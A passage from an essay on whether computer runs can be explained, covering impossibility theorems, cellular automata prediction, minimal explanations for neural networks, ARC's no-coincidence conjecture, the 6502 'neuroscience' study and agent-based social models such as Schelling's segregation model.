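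### Accuracy against simplicity

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for a similar conclusion without studying any particular system. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that an advanced AI will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. Such a decision depends on everything the system took into account. An explanation that includes all of it is roughly as complicated as the system, and so beyond human understanding. A shorter explanation leaves something out, so it is not completely accurate.

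A program might decide on loans by weighing 500 facts about each applicant. If it turns someone down and the bank says her income was too low, that explanation is inaccurate by Yampolskiy's standard, because the other 499 facts also affected her score.

This standard is too strict, because a statement can leave something out and still be true. The bank can rerun the program to check whether it would have approved the loan had her income been £5,000 higher and everything else the same. If it would have, that fact is a causal explanation in the same sense as the one for the drawing program's crash. The standard would also mean that nobody has explained the DynamoDB outage, since AWS's account left out nearly everything its processors did that night.

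Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for decisions that don't depend on any single fact. Suppose that each of the 500 facts lowered the applicant's score slightly, and that she would still have been refused if any one of them had been different. Then no short list of facts decided the outcome, and "many small things counted against her" may be the best explanation anyone can give her. People will probably meet cases like this. But a mind that could hold 500 facts and their weights at once would understand the refusal, so this too is a human limit. How many decisions it affects depends on how actual systems work, and a general argument about accuracy can't establish that.

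### Trust without an explanation

One response is that people often don't need an explanation. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that simulations are opaque but argue that people may trust the results if the simulation is a reliable process, roughly one that gives correct results most of the time. This view, which they call computational reliabilism, extends a familiar idea about knowledge. Most people can't explain how their eyesight works, but they are justified in believing what they see in good light because eyesight is usually accurate in those conditions.

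Engineers can test whether a program is reliable without following its steps. For instance, they commonly run it on problems whose answers they already know and compare the results. This is a good defence of using simulations, and it would be unreasonable to reject every weather forecast because nobody can check the arithmetic by hand.

Reliabilism offers much less to someone faced with a surprise. A good record may justify believing that a surprising result is correct, but it doesn't explain why the result came about. If the surprise is a failure, people were misled by relying on the record. Humphreys has similarly objected that a method's errors can be too rare to affect its statistics and still so serious that people should stop calling it reliable. A program that identifies suspects correctly in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 has an excellent record, but its one error could send an innocent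 person to prison. Reliabilism therefore doesn't refute the fourth position, but only denies that it has the alarming consequences people might expect.

### Opacity comes in degrees

Beisbart challenges the position more directly, arguing that opacity should not be defined by what people cannot possibly know, because then nothing could ever reduce it. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. San Pedro also argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees.

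Beisbart's example is a British climate model that predicted a rise in sea level of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Someone could explain that number by the computer's electrical states or by the calculations it made, but both explanations are too long for anybody to know. A third explanation consists of the simulated climate's starting state, the equations that govern it, and the fact that the program solves them closely enough. Scientists can know all of that, although testing the program takes work, and in this sense they know why the model predicted 0.44 metres.

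Understanding is harder, because it includes being able to say what would have happened if things had been slightly different. For example, it includes knowing how much the sea would have risen if the modellers had represented clouds in another way, or what change would have produced a rise of half a metre. Beisbart thinks such questions are extremely difficult to answer by reasoning about the model.

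Climate modellers can answer some questions about what would happen if something were different by changing the model and running it again. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research did this when new emissions data made their model too warm. O'Loughlin reports that they ran it nearly 300 times with different settings before they traced most of the change to the way it produced clouds. They could see what happened under each group of settings without anybody having to follow the arithmetic.

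## What the impossibility theorems say about explaining a single run

The climate modellers who ran their model nearly 300 times could count on every run to finish, but there is no such guarantee for programs in general. The best-known impossibility theorems about software start from this fact. Most of them concern prediction, or methods that have to work for every program. They imply much less about one program that has already run, though people sometimes cite them as proof that nobody could ever understand some programs.

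### The halting problem

Turing's theorem of 1936, in its modern form, is that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had written such a program, H. Given a program P and an input x, it always returns the right answer, either "stops" or "runs for ever". Then anyone could use H to write this:

```
D(P):
    if H(P, P) = "stops":
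        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

The input to D is the text of a program P. D uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. (A program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code.) When D runs on its own text, it loops for ever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

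The proof shows only that H fails on one program built for that purpose, and another method might handle that program easily. For any single program and input, the answer is either "stops" or "runs for ever", so one of two one-line programs prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which. Some single cases are still very hard, such as a program that searches through every proof from the standard axioms of mathematics for a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, this program will never stop, but Kurt Gödel showed that nobody can prove that it never stops from the axioms themselves.

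The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory and no further input has 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. This gives a general method for deciding whether a program on a real machine will halt, but the method is useless in practice because even one kilobyte of memory has a number of possible states that is 2,467 digits long.

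### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. Take the question of whether a program ever prints ERROR. To find out whether some program P stops on an input x, someone could write a new program T:

```
T:
    run P on x, showing nothing
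    print ERROR
```

If P stops on x, T prints ERROR. If P runs for ever, T never reaches its second line. A method that could always tell whether a program prints ERROR would therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no such method. For any other behaviour, the second line of T becomes a program that has it. (If a program that does nothing for ever already counts as having the behaviour, as it does for "never prints ERROR", the same argument works for the opposite behaviour.)

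Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Anyone can find out whether a program prints ERROR in its first million steps by running it for a million steps.

### When the run is over

A finished run has a complete, finite trace. Neither theorem prevents someone from searching that trace to find out whether the program printed ERROR or which line last changed a variable.

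Causal explanation is less straightforward, because it depends on runs that never took place. Suppose a shop's program crashed at noon after a customer ordered three items, and an engineer asks whether it would ever have crashed if she had ordered four. The altered run might continue for ever without crashing, and no method can recognise this in every case. But engineers rarely need to know what would happen over unlimited time. They can run the program with four items to find out whether it would have crashed by noon, or within ten times as many steps as the original run. The halting problem therefore affects only causal explanations that make claims about an unlimited future.

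### The nearest thing to a theorem about irreducibility

Wolfram's idea that some processes have no shortcut is closely related to a problem that people can prove things about. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* defines the prediction problem for an automaton as finding the colour of a particular cell after t steps, given the starting cells. For a one-row automaton in which each cell depends on the three cells above it, simulation takes t² cell updates, which an ordinary computer can manage. With a processor for every cell, each row takes one round, so the simulation takes t rounds.

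Under rule 90, many more processors can finish in far fewer rounds. A cell's colour depends on whether an odd number of certain starting cells were black. Processors can combine those cells in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a million steps take a few dozen rounds. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NC is the class of problems that a reasonable number of processors can solve together very quickly, as with rule 90.

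A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be translated into it. If one P-complete problem had a fast parallel method, they all would, and P would equal NC. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* describes these problems as the most likely to be inherently sequential. The standard example is finding the output of a network of logic gates, where each gate needs the results of earlier ones. To prove that an automaton's prediction problem is P-complete, researchers show how to build any such network into the starting pattern, so that predicting one cell gives the network's output. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved this for rule 110, as *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) notes.

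So if P and NC differ, which nearly everyone believes but nobody has proved, no parallel method can predict rule 110 as quickly as rule 90. This is still weaker than irreducibility, because the theorem doesn't rule out a method that needs only a thousand rounds to predict a million steps. The 2009 paper constructs deliberately slow P-complete automata that take, for example, n² steps to imitate n steps of another machine. Anyone who recognised such a run could replace a million steps with a thousand by running the other machine directly.

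An automaton that can carry out any computation is not necessarily P-complete. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) gives examples that can carry out any computation but only inefficiently, on an assumption similar to P ≠ NC. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far when it argues that, because rule 110 can compute anything, finding a cell's colour requires simulating every step "without shortcuts". A table that advances the automaton two rows at a time halves the number of steps.

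How the cells are connected can affect the difficulty of prediction as much as the rule does. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies a majority rule under which a cell that has changed colour never changes back. A parallel computer can quickly predict the result on a single row, but prediction is P-complete for a two-dimensional automaton built from the same rule.

None of this difficulty remains after the run. Each cell in a full trace depends on only three cells in the row above, so t² processors could each check one cell and confirm the entire trace in a single round, even though the steps themselves may have had to happen one after another.

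### A proof that assumes its conclusion

In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) claims to prove much more: that autonomous systems are computationally irreducible, and that nobody can predict an irreducible system without simulating it. Azadi defines a process as irreducible if, for almost all inputs, no method is significantly more efficient than simulation, so the second claim is already part of the definition. The example is rule 110, whose irreducibility Azadi attributes to Cook and Wolfram, but Cook proved only that rule 110 can carry out any computation.

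The formal version of the definition has a worse problem, because it requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. The process's own code already turns the input into the output, and its length stays the same however long it runs. A thousand-character program that runs for a billion steps therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does any other program whose running time keeps growing. Another of Azadi's theorems relies on individual starting states for which a question is undecidable, but no such states exist, because only an infinite set of questions can be undecidable.

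### One run of rule 30

P-completeness concerns methods that have to work for every starting row. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offers prizes for answers to three questions about one particular run, which starts with a single black cell. Under rule 30, a cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour, reversed if the cell itself or its right-hand neighbour is black. The questions are whether the column directly below the starting cell ever begins to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in it in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell always takes at least about n steps of work. If the answer to the last question is yes, this run has no large shortcut.

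All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem. Two papers from September 2026 make some progress. In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) proved that if a run starts with a finite, non-zero number of black cells, no column ever settles on a single colour. Under the rule, a white cell stays white only if its two neighbours match. If a cell stays white for ever, the cells to its right therefore determine all those to its left, and beyond some point every second cell to the left must be black. This is impossible with finitely many black cells. According to Condrey, Erica Jen's 1986 work had already ruled out a column that stays black. Condrey leaves open the next case, a column that eventually repeats with a period of two.

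*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out small versions of one possible shortcut, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n, lowest first, and returns the colour of the nth cell. Such a machine would take only about 20 steps to find the colour of the millionth cell. The paper shows from the first 131,072 cells that it would need at least 8,191 states. This result does not rule out larger machines or any other kind of shortcut.

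### Looking for the shortest explanation

The full trace of a finished run is a complete account of it, but usually far too long. Other theorems concern how hard it is to find a short account.

The halting problem is also the reason why, as Weiser proved, no slicing tool can always find the smallest slice. In this program, Q stands for any other program that doesn't touch the total:

```
1  n = input
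2  total = 0
3  if n > 10:
4      run Q
5      total = 5
6  print total
```

If Q stops, the program prints 5 for large orders, so the slice for the total on line 6 must include line 5. If Q runs forever, the program reaches line 6 only when n is 10 or less, and the smallest slice omits line 5. A method that always found the smallest slice would therefore solve the halting problem.

A finite search is enough to explain a recorded run that has finished. Someone could delete each possible set of lines in turn, rerun the rest of the program on the recorded input, and stop any version that exceeds an agreed number of steps. But a 100-line program has 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to test.

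Explaining the output of a neural network can require a similar search. Suppose a lender's program gives an applicant 5 points for fact A, 4 for B, 3 for C, 2 for D and 1 for E, and approves anyone with at least 8. An applicant with only C, D and E gets 6 points, so the program refuses her. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about her that would guarantee the refusal whatever the other facts were. Lacking both A and B is a sufficient reason, since C, D and E give at most 6 points. It is also a smallest one, because no single fact guarantees refusal. Even someone without A, which is worth the most, could get 10 points from the rest.

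Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that the difficulty of finding a smallest sufficient reason depends on the type of program. For a single layer of weights, as in this example, a computer can find one quickly by taking the most influential facts first. This also works for the program that weighs 500 facts about each applicant, although the smallest reason may include hundreds of them. For networks with several layers, the problem is at least as hard as any in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It is probably harder, because even checking a proposed reason can be a huge task. If a reason mentions 10 of 500 yes-or-no facts, there are 2⁴⁹⁰ ways to fill in the others.

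Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved similar results in 2025 about finding a circuit, a part of a neural network that does the same job as the whole. Even finding the smallest circuit that gives the right output on one particular input is as hard as any problem in NP. They also showed that some more modest tasks are easy, such as finding a working circuit with at least one neuron it cannot lose. Because the whole network gives the right output, removing its neurons one by one must make the output wrong at some point, unless the right answer survives even with no neurons left. Testing the network halfway through the removals, then halfway through the remaining range, and so on, finds such a point among a million neurons in about twenty tests. The neurons left just before that point form a working circuit, though many of them may be unnecessary. Delta debugging similarly settles for a result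 that may not be the smallest.

### What changed in October 2026

These results about networks mean that no method is both fast and always right unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. They don't establish how slow the best method must be, so researchers have often relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for that. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to ETH, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero.

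OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows roughly like 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), which is eventually less than any 2ᶜⁿ. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by a Claude model.

The assumption P ≠ NP still stands, as do the results that depend only on it. But P ≠ NP is compatible with a method that takes 2 to the power √n steps. For 500 facts, that would be about five million steps, whereas 2⁵⁰⁰ has 151 digits. Some of the results that Adolfi and colleagues proved, for networks that are small in certain respects, instead assume that the classes FPT and W[1] differ. ETH implies that they do, so the refutation of ETH removes an important reason to believe this but doesn't show that it is false.

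The new algorithm doesn't provide a practical way to find explanations. Computational Complexity points out that it doesn't speed up every problem in NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can create too many variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to help.

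### Proving that nothing shorter exists

Someone who can't find a short explanation may want to prove that none exists. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a limit on such proofs for Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of data.

Suppose a set of axioms proves only true statements, and a 100,000-bit program goes through all the proofs from those axioms until it finds one showing that some particular string has no description shorter than a million bits, then prints that string. If the search succeeded, the program would itself be a description of the string shorter than a million bits, and the axioms would have proved something false. So the search never succeeds, and the axioms cannot prove of any particular string that it has no description shorter than a million bits.

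Yet it is true of almost all long strings. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than a million bits, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰¹⁰ strings of 1,000,010 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of those strings can be produced by such a short program.

Chaitin's limit applies to the log of a finished run, as it does to any other data. Above a certain length, it prevents anyone from proving that a description of the log is the shortest possible, but people can still find short descriptions. The limit holds only if descriptions can take any amount of time to unpack. If we consider only programs that print the log within a billion steps, a finite search through all the shorter programs would show whether one of them does so, though the search would take far too long to carry out.

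The limit is also less relevant to the fourth position than it may seem. The code and the recorded inputs already form a short description of most full traces, but people still want an explanation. Lacking a proof that a log is complicated also doesn't make the log easier to understand.

### Mechanisms that somebody has hidden

Sometimes a short explanation exists but other people can't find it. Most cryptographers believe that programmers can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can use the scrambled code to learn anything about the original in a reasonable time, except which outputs it gives for which inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats the possibility of such scrambling as a serious obstacle to explaining these networks.

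Someone with the scrambled code can replay a run and test what caused its result, but cannot recover the original mechanism, which the person who wrote the program may be able to describe in a paragraph. ARC therefore proposes to record each structure in a neural network as it forms during training, rather than rely on the finished weights.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC also conjectures that short reasons exist for a large class of surprising facts about programs. The idea began with the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

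The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into an exact statement about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a checking program V, running in polynomial time, that takes a circuit and a proposed reason and meets two conditions:

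- For every circuit with the property, V accepts some reason whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no reason at all.

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that does too. We would therefore expect about a million such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about one in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. ARC suggests building random circuits from n² layers of small gates, which allows at most about 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ different circuits at this size, so luck alone would almost certainly not produce the property in any of them. Yet some circuits do have it, and the reason can be very short. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

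This is a good argument that circuits with the property have some special structure, but it gives less support to the claim that a short text can always describe that structure in a form that one program can check. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, not just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. It would mean that every problem with quickly checkable proofs for "yes" answers also has them for "no" answers. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one more plausible assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture would imply arbitrarily stronger forms.

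A reason that V accepts only has to make the property plausible, not prove it. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, the chance that it has the property rises to about 37%. V has to accept that structure as a reason, even though most circuits like this don't have the property.

The conjecture doesn't contradict the results about hard searches, because a short reason can exist even if finding it takes far too long. The reason also need not be one a person could follow. ARC states that it isn't looking for explanations people can understand, since it wants to use them in calculations. And the conjecture concerns only facts that would otherwise be outrageously unlikely. If the R-pentomino was going to settle down at all, it had to do so at some step, and step 1,103 is no more suspicious than step 1,097. Many surprises in software are like this, so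 even if the conjecture is true, they may have no reason beyond the run itself.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. To say which properties would be coincidences, they had to find untrained networks that behave like random functions. They found that wide, deep networks with random weights give almost independent outputs for different inputs only if the activation function, the fixed curve that each neuron applies to its total input, is not a straight line and averages to zero when those totals follow a bell curve centred on zero. The tanh curve meets both conditions. The more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets them only if it is shifted down by about 0.4. The coincidence they propose is that no input in a chosen set makes all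 the outputs negative. They think a proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, while a refutation would suggest that inscrutable circuits can be common.

The conjecture remains open. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that, if true, it is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by sheer luck. A simpler version about counting triangles in random graphs turned out to be true, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. In *A Mike's-Eye View* (June 2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

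Most of ARC's recent work is on a related idea, the matching sampling principle, introduced in *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025). According to this principle, someone who works from a program's structure can estimate its average output at least as well as someone who runs it on random inputs. ARC had hoped that working from the structure would always be strictly better. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is very likely false, because an OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a closely related statement. They checked the counterexample with the proof-checking language Lean. They consider it only a small setback for the original principle, and it doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture.

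### Which of these limits are absolute

The theorems look much less threatening once we apply them to a single finished run:

| Obstacle | What it depends on | Grade of limit for a finished run |
|---|---|---|
| halting problem, Rice's theorem | unlimited memory | none for what happened; absolute for a general method of deciding what would "ever" have happened |
| P-completeness | P ≠ NC | none for checking the trace; practical for testing altered runs |
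| finding the smallest slice | no unproved assumption | practical, given a limit on steps |
| finding the smallest reason or circuit | P ≠ NP | practical |
| recovering a scrambled mechanism | cryptographers' assumptions | practical |
| proving that no shorter description exists | axioms that prove only truths | absolute above a certain length |

A search that would outlast the sun is still a practical obstacle, because a finite explainer with enough time could complete it. A better method, a lucky guess or a record kept by the programmer might make the search unnecessary.

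None of the theorems in the table sets a limit on what people can understand. Their limits are in steps and bits, and a person may understand a long proof with a simple idea more easily than a short but tangled one. To establish a human limit, someone would have to study a particular system and show, for example, that the smallest sufficient reason for a loan refusal contains 300 facts.

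## Whether a full record of a run amounts to an explanation

Someone who has the full trace of a finished run and can repeat the run at will has every fact about it that a computer could supply, but may still not understand what happened. In 2017 two researchers tested this on a machine that engineers already understood completely.

### A processor studied like a brain

The MOS 6502 is a processor from 1975 that ran many early home computers and game consoles. A team called Visual6502 photographed the exposed chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) are connected. Their simulation is accurate enough to run video games. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and analysed the recordings as neuroscientists analyse recordings of a brain. They hoped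 for something like the explanation engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, such as an adder.

First they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others each stopped two and 186 each stopped only one. Those 186 belong to simple circuits such as adders, and no part of the chip is specific to a game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

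Their other methods also found real structure without showing how the chip works:

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| grouping transistors by their connections | groups with distinct roles, such as storing a value | how the groups work together |
| comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few very close matches | these transistors don't directly control brightness |
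| comparing transistors with one another | weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall | what the coordination achieves |
| averaging activity over regions of the chip | rhythms like those of a brain | the rhythms are by-products |
| testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, which holds results | in Pitfall, that the accumulator also affects the registers |
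| summarising all the transistors in six signals | signals that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | how the chip carries out an instruction |

Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data isn't enough for understanding. They concluded that these methods would not let neuroscientists understand the chip, but not that neuroscientists could never understand it. They thought it would have helped to control exactly which instructions the chip was executing, or to have a better theory. For example, someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

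The simulation already reproduced everything the chip did, but *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) requires an account of a system to be economical as well as faithful. This rules out simply storing a simulation of the whole system.

### Better lesions and better questions

Disabling one part at a time is misleading when parts can stand in for each other. Suppose a game runs as long as either transistor A or transistor B works. Breaking only A or only B changes nothing, so someone using this method would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

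Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, disabled parts in combination instead. They gave each part its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in performance when the part is added to the system, taken over many orders of adding the parts to an empty system. In the example, whichever of A and B is added first makes the game run and the other changes nothing, so each scores a half.

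Fakhar and Hilgetag's test case was a small evolved neural network that played Space Invaders, scoring 337 on average against 148 for random play. The most damaging single cut was to a connection that ran from one neuron back to itself. Yet removing that neuron along with the connection had little effect. When they tested combinations of cuts, the same neuron ranked as the most important in the network. The ranking is a clear improvement as a causal explanation, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. They had to examine the network's workings separately to find that the most important connections let two neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

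Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, object to the question Jonas and Kording asked rather than to their methods. Jonas and Kording studied ten seconds of each game with nobody playing it. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first work out what the game needs (the positions and shapes on the screen, the score, and the response to the joystick) and then ask how the chip provides it. Krakauer and colleagues think that without this first step, even a complete recording of a real game would explain little, because it would contain endless patterns and no indication of which are worth pursuing. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that the study had plenty of data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

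These replies are convincing, because people who had such a theory got much further with the same reconstruction of the chip. Steil (2010), in the talk *Reverse Engineering the MOS 6502 CPU*, mentions new insights into its "illegal" opcodes, which are instruction codes that the designers never documented but the chip executes anyway. One of these, A7, loads a number into two registers at once:

```
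code   in binary    what the chip loads

A5     1010 0101    the accumulator
A6     1010 0110    register X
A7     1010 0111    both
```

The circuits that decode instructions check only some of each instruction's eight binary digits. The final 1 in A5 selects the accumulator, and the 1 in second-to-last place in A6 selects register X. A7 has both 1s, so it selects both. The mechanism behind this surprising behaviour is short, and an engineer can read it from the wiring.

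### Growing a pattern to explain it

Some social scientists give simulation a much larger role in explanation. In an agent-based model, many simulated people, households or firms each follow their own rules and respond to those around them. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, gives the field a motto: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." By this standard, to explain how a social pattern arose, a researcher has to find individual-level rules that produce it in simulation.

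Epstein treats generating a pattern as necessary but not sufficient for explaining it. His example is a well-known mathematical procedure that draws a lifelike fern by adding the tip, then some outer branches, then a piece of root, then more of the tip. No fern grows that way, so the procedure reproduces the fern's shape without explaining how it forms.

Epstein's main target is the idea that some properties of wholes can never be explained. British philosophers known as emergentists held this view in the 1920s. One of them, C. D. Broad, wrote in 1925 that nothing known about oxygen or hydrogen separately gave any reason to expect them to combine. That was true at the time, but within a few years quantum mechanics was beginning to explain chemical bonds. Epstein accuses the emergentists of preserving a "mystery gap" between the parts and the whole. If someone claims that no description of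 a single bee could explain the hive, he replies that their description leaves out how a bee responds to other bees.

He also argues that every run of a program corresponds to a deduction of its result from the rules and the starting state, even if the program uses random-looking numbers calculated from a seed. Anything that people can grow on a computer is therefore deducible, so it can't be emergent in Broad's sense. This is correct, but a result can be deducible without being explained. A deduction with a billion steps proves that the result follows from the rules without showing which of them was responsible.

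### Schelling's model of segregation

The best-known pattern grown in this way is residential segregation. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling studied what happens when members of two groups choose where to live based on who their neighbours are. *Spatial Dynamics of Human Populations* describes a version in which people are happy unless their own group is outnumbered among their neighbours. Since everybody accepts an even split, one might expect a well-mixed town to stay mixed.

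Here is a small example with six households of each group, X and O, and four empty cells. A household's neighbours are those in the eight surrounding cells, and it wants at least half of them to belong to its own group. We go through the board row by row, starting at the top left. A household with too few neighbours of its own group moves to the first empty cell, in the same order, where it would have enough:

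```
start       3 moves     6 moves     9 moves

X O X O     O O X .     O O X X     O O X X
O . . X     O X . X     O O X X     O O X X
X . . O     X . . O     . . . .     O O X .
O X O X     O X O X     O X O X     . . . X
```

The X in the top left corner moves first because both its neighbours are O. It goes diagonally into the centre, where two of its four neighbours are X. After nine moves every X and O is content, and the groups have separated completely. The share of neighbouring pairs that are alike has risen from 4 of 16 to 20 of 27.

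No household wanted this. But each move leaves a household's old neighbours with one fewer of their own group nearby and changes the balance in its new neighbourhood, so one move can make others necessary.

In this example, households move only if doing so makes them content. According to Hayes (2013), Schelling's first version, which he worked out on paper with households arranged along a single line, had the same restriction. *The Schelling model of segregation* points out that changing the rule households use to accept a new place can change the outcome dramatically.

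### Different rules can grow the same pattern

Schelling's model shows that choices like these are enough to produce segregation, but not that they produced it in any actual city. Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, got segregation from a different assumption, that everyone most prefers a neighbourhood that is half black and half white. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, criticise Schelling's model for disregarding structural racism and redlining, the practice of refusing loans in black neighbourhoods. *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls it extremely beautiful but irrelevant to how segregation in America began. Schelling himself attributed some segregation to the practices of organisations and only some to individual choices.

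In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, Grüne-Yanoff develops this objection using a model that Epstein helped to build. The model simulates the Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona from about 800 to 1300 and then disappeared. The modellers reconstructed the valley's rainfall, soil and groundwater, and gave simulated households rules for farming, moving and having children. The simulated population rose and fell at roughly the right times and collapsed around 1300, but some households always stayed in the valley. The modellers concluded that environmental conditions alone probably did not drive everyone out.

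Grüne-Yanoff compares this with the simulation of a car crash, which can explain why a windscreen broke because it uses well-confirmed laws of mechanics and measurements of the actual car. Nobody can observe how the Anasazi made decisions, and other rules reproduce the same history about as well, such as rules in which the agents are individuals instead of households. Researchers can try to decide between two or three possible causes, but if a model offers thousands, most of the work of finding the actual cause remains.

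He thinks such models might still show what functions a system needs, even when they get the causes wrong. Climate researchers once ran a simulated atmosphere that became chaotic after about four weeks. They stabilised it by adding the false assumption that friction never turns the energy of moving air into heat. The assumption couldn't explain what keeps the real atmosphere stable, but it did show that something must be stabilising it.

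Grüne-Yanoff is right about the Anasazi, but his objection is much weaker when the thing to be explained is the program. The rules the simulated households followed are in the code, so nobody has to guess them. It can still be very hard to find out which of those rules, settings and starting conditions were responsible for the outcome, because, as Larooij and Törnberg note, a model with enough interacting agents is itself a complex system. A researcher may then have to explain the simulation as well as the society.

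*Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) proposes making use of the many possible rules that could produce the same pattern. Researchers choose the pattern they want to explain and use artificial evolution to find rules that produce it, instead of designing agents by hand. This is a good way to discover rival explanations that nobody had thought of, but researchers still need other evidence to choose between them.

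### When the result comes from an incidental choice

A modeller testing an idea about society also has to make many decisions unrelated to it, such as the order in which agents act. If one of these decisions causes the result, the result is an artefact. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) classifies such problems and suggests ways to avoid them while building and testing a model.

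The modeller doesn't know about some of these decisions. Most computers store decimal fractions inexactly, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. If an agent should act only when its savings exceed 0.3, and it has saved 0.1 and then 0.2, it will act when it shouldn't.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms is a good example of how much can depend on incidental choices. Twenty agents get chances to cheat, which benefits the cheater and slightly harms everyone else. An agent's boldness determines how readily it cheats, and its vengefulness determines how readily it punishes cheaters. Punishing also harms the punisher. More successful agents leave more offspring, with occasional mutations. When Axelrod also let agents punish those who had failed to punish a cheater, a norm against cheating became established in all five of his 100-generation runs.

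In 2005 José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo published their own version of the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. They could get the opposite result by running it for longer, slightly changing some parameters, or changing arbitrary assumptions, such as the exact method for choosing which agents reproduce.

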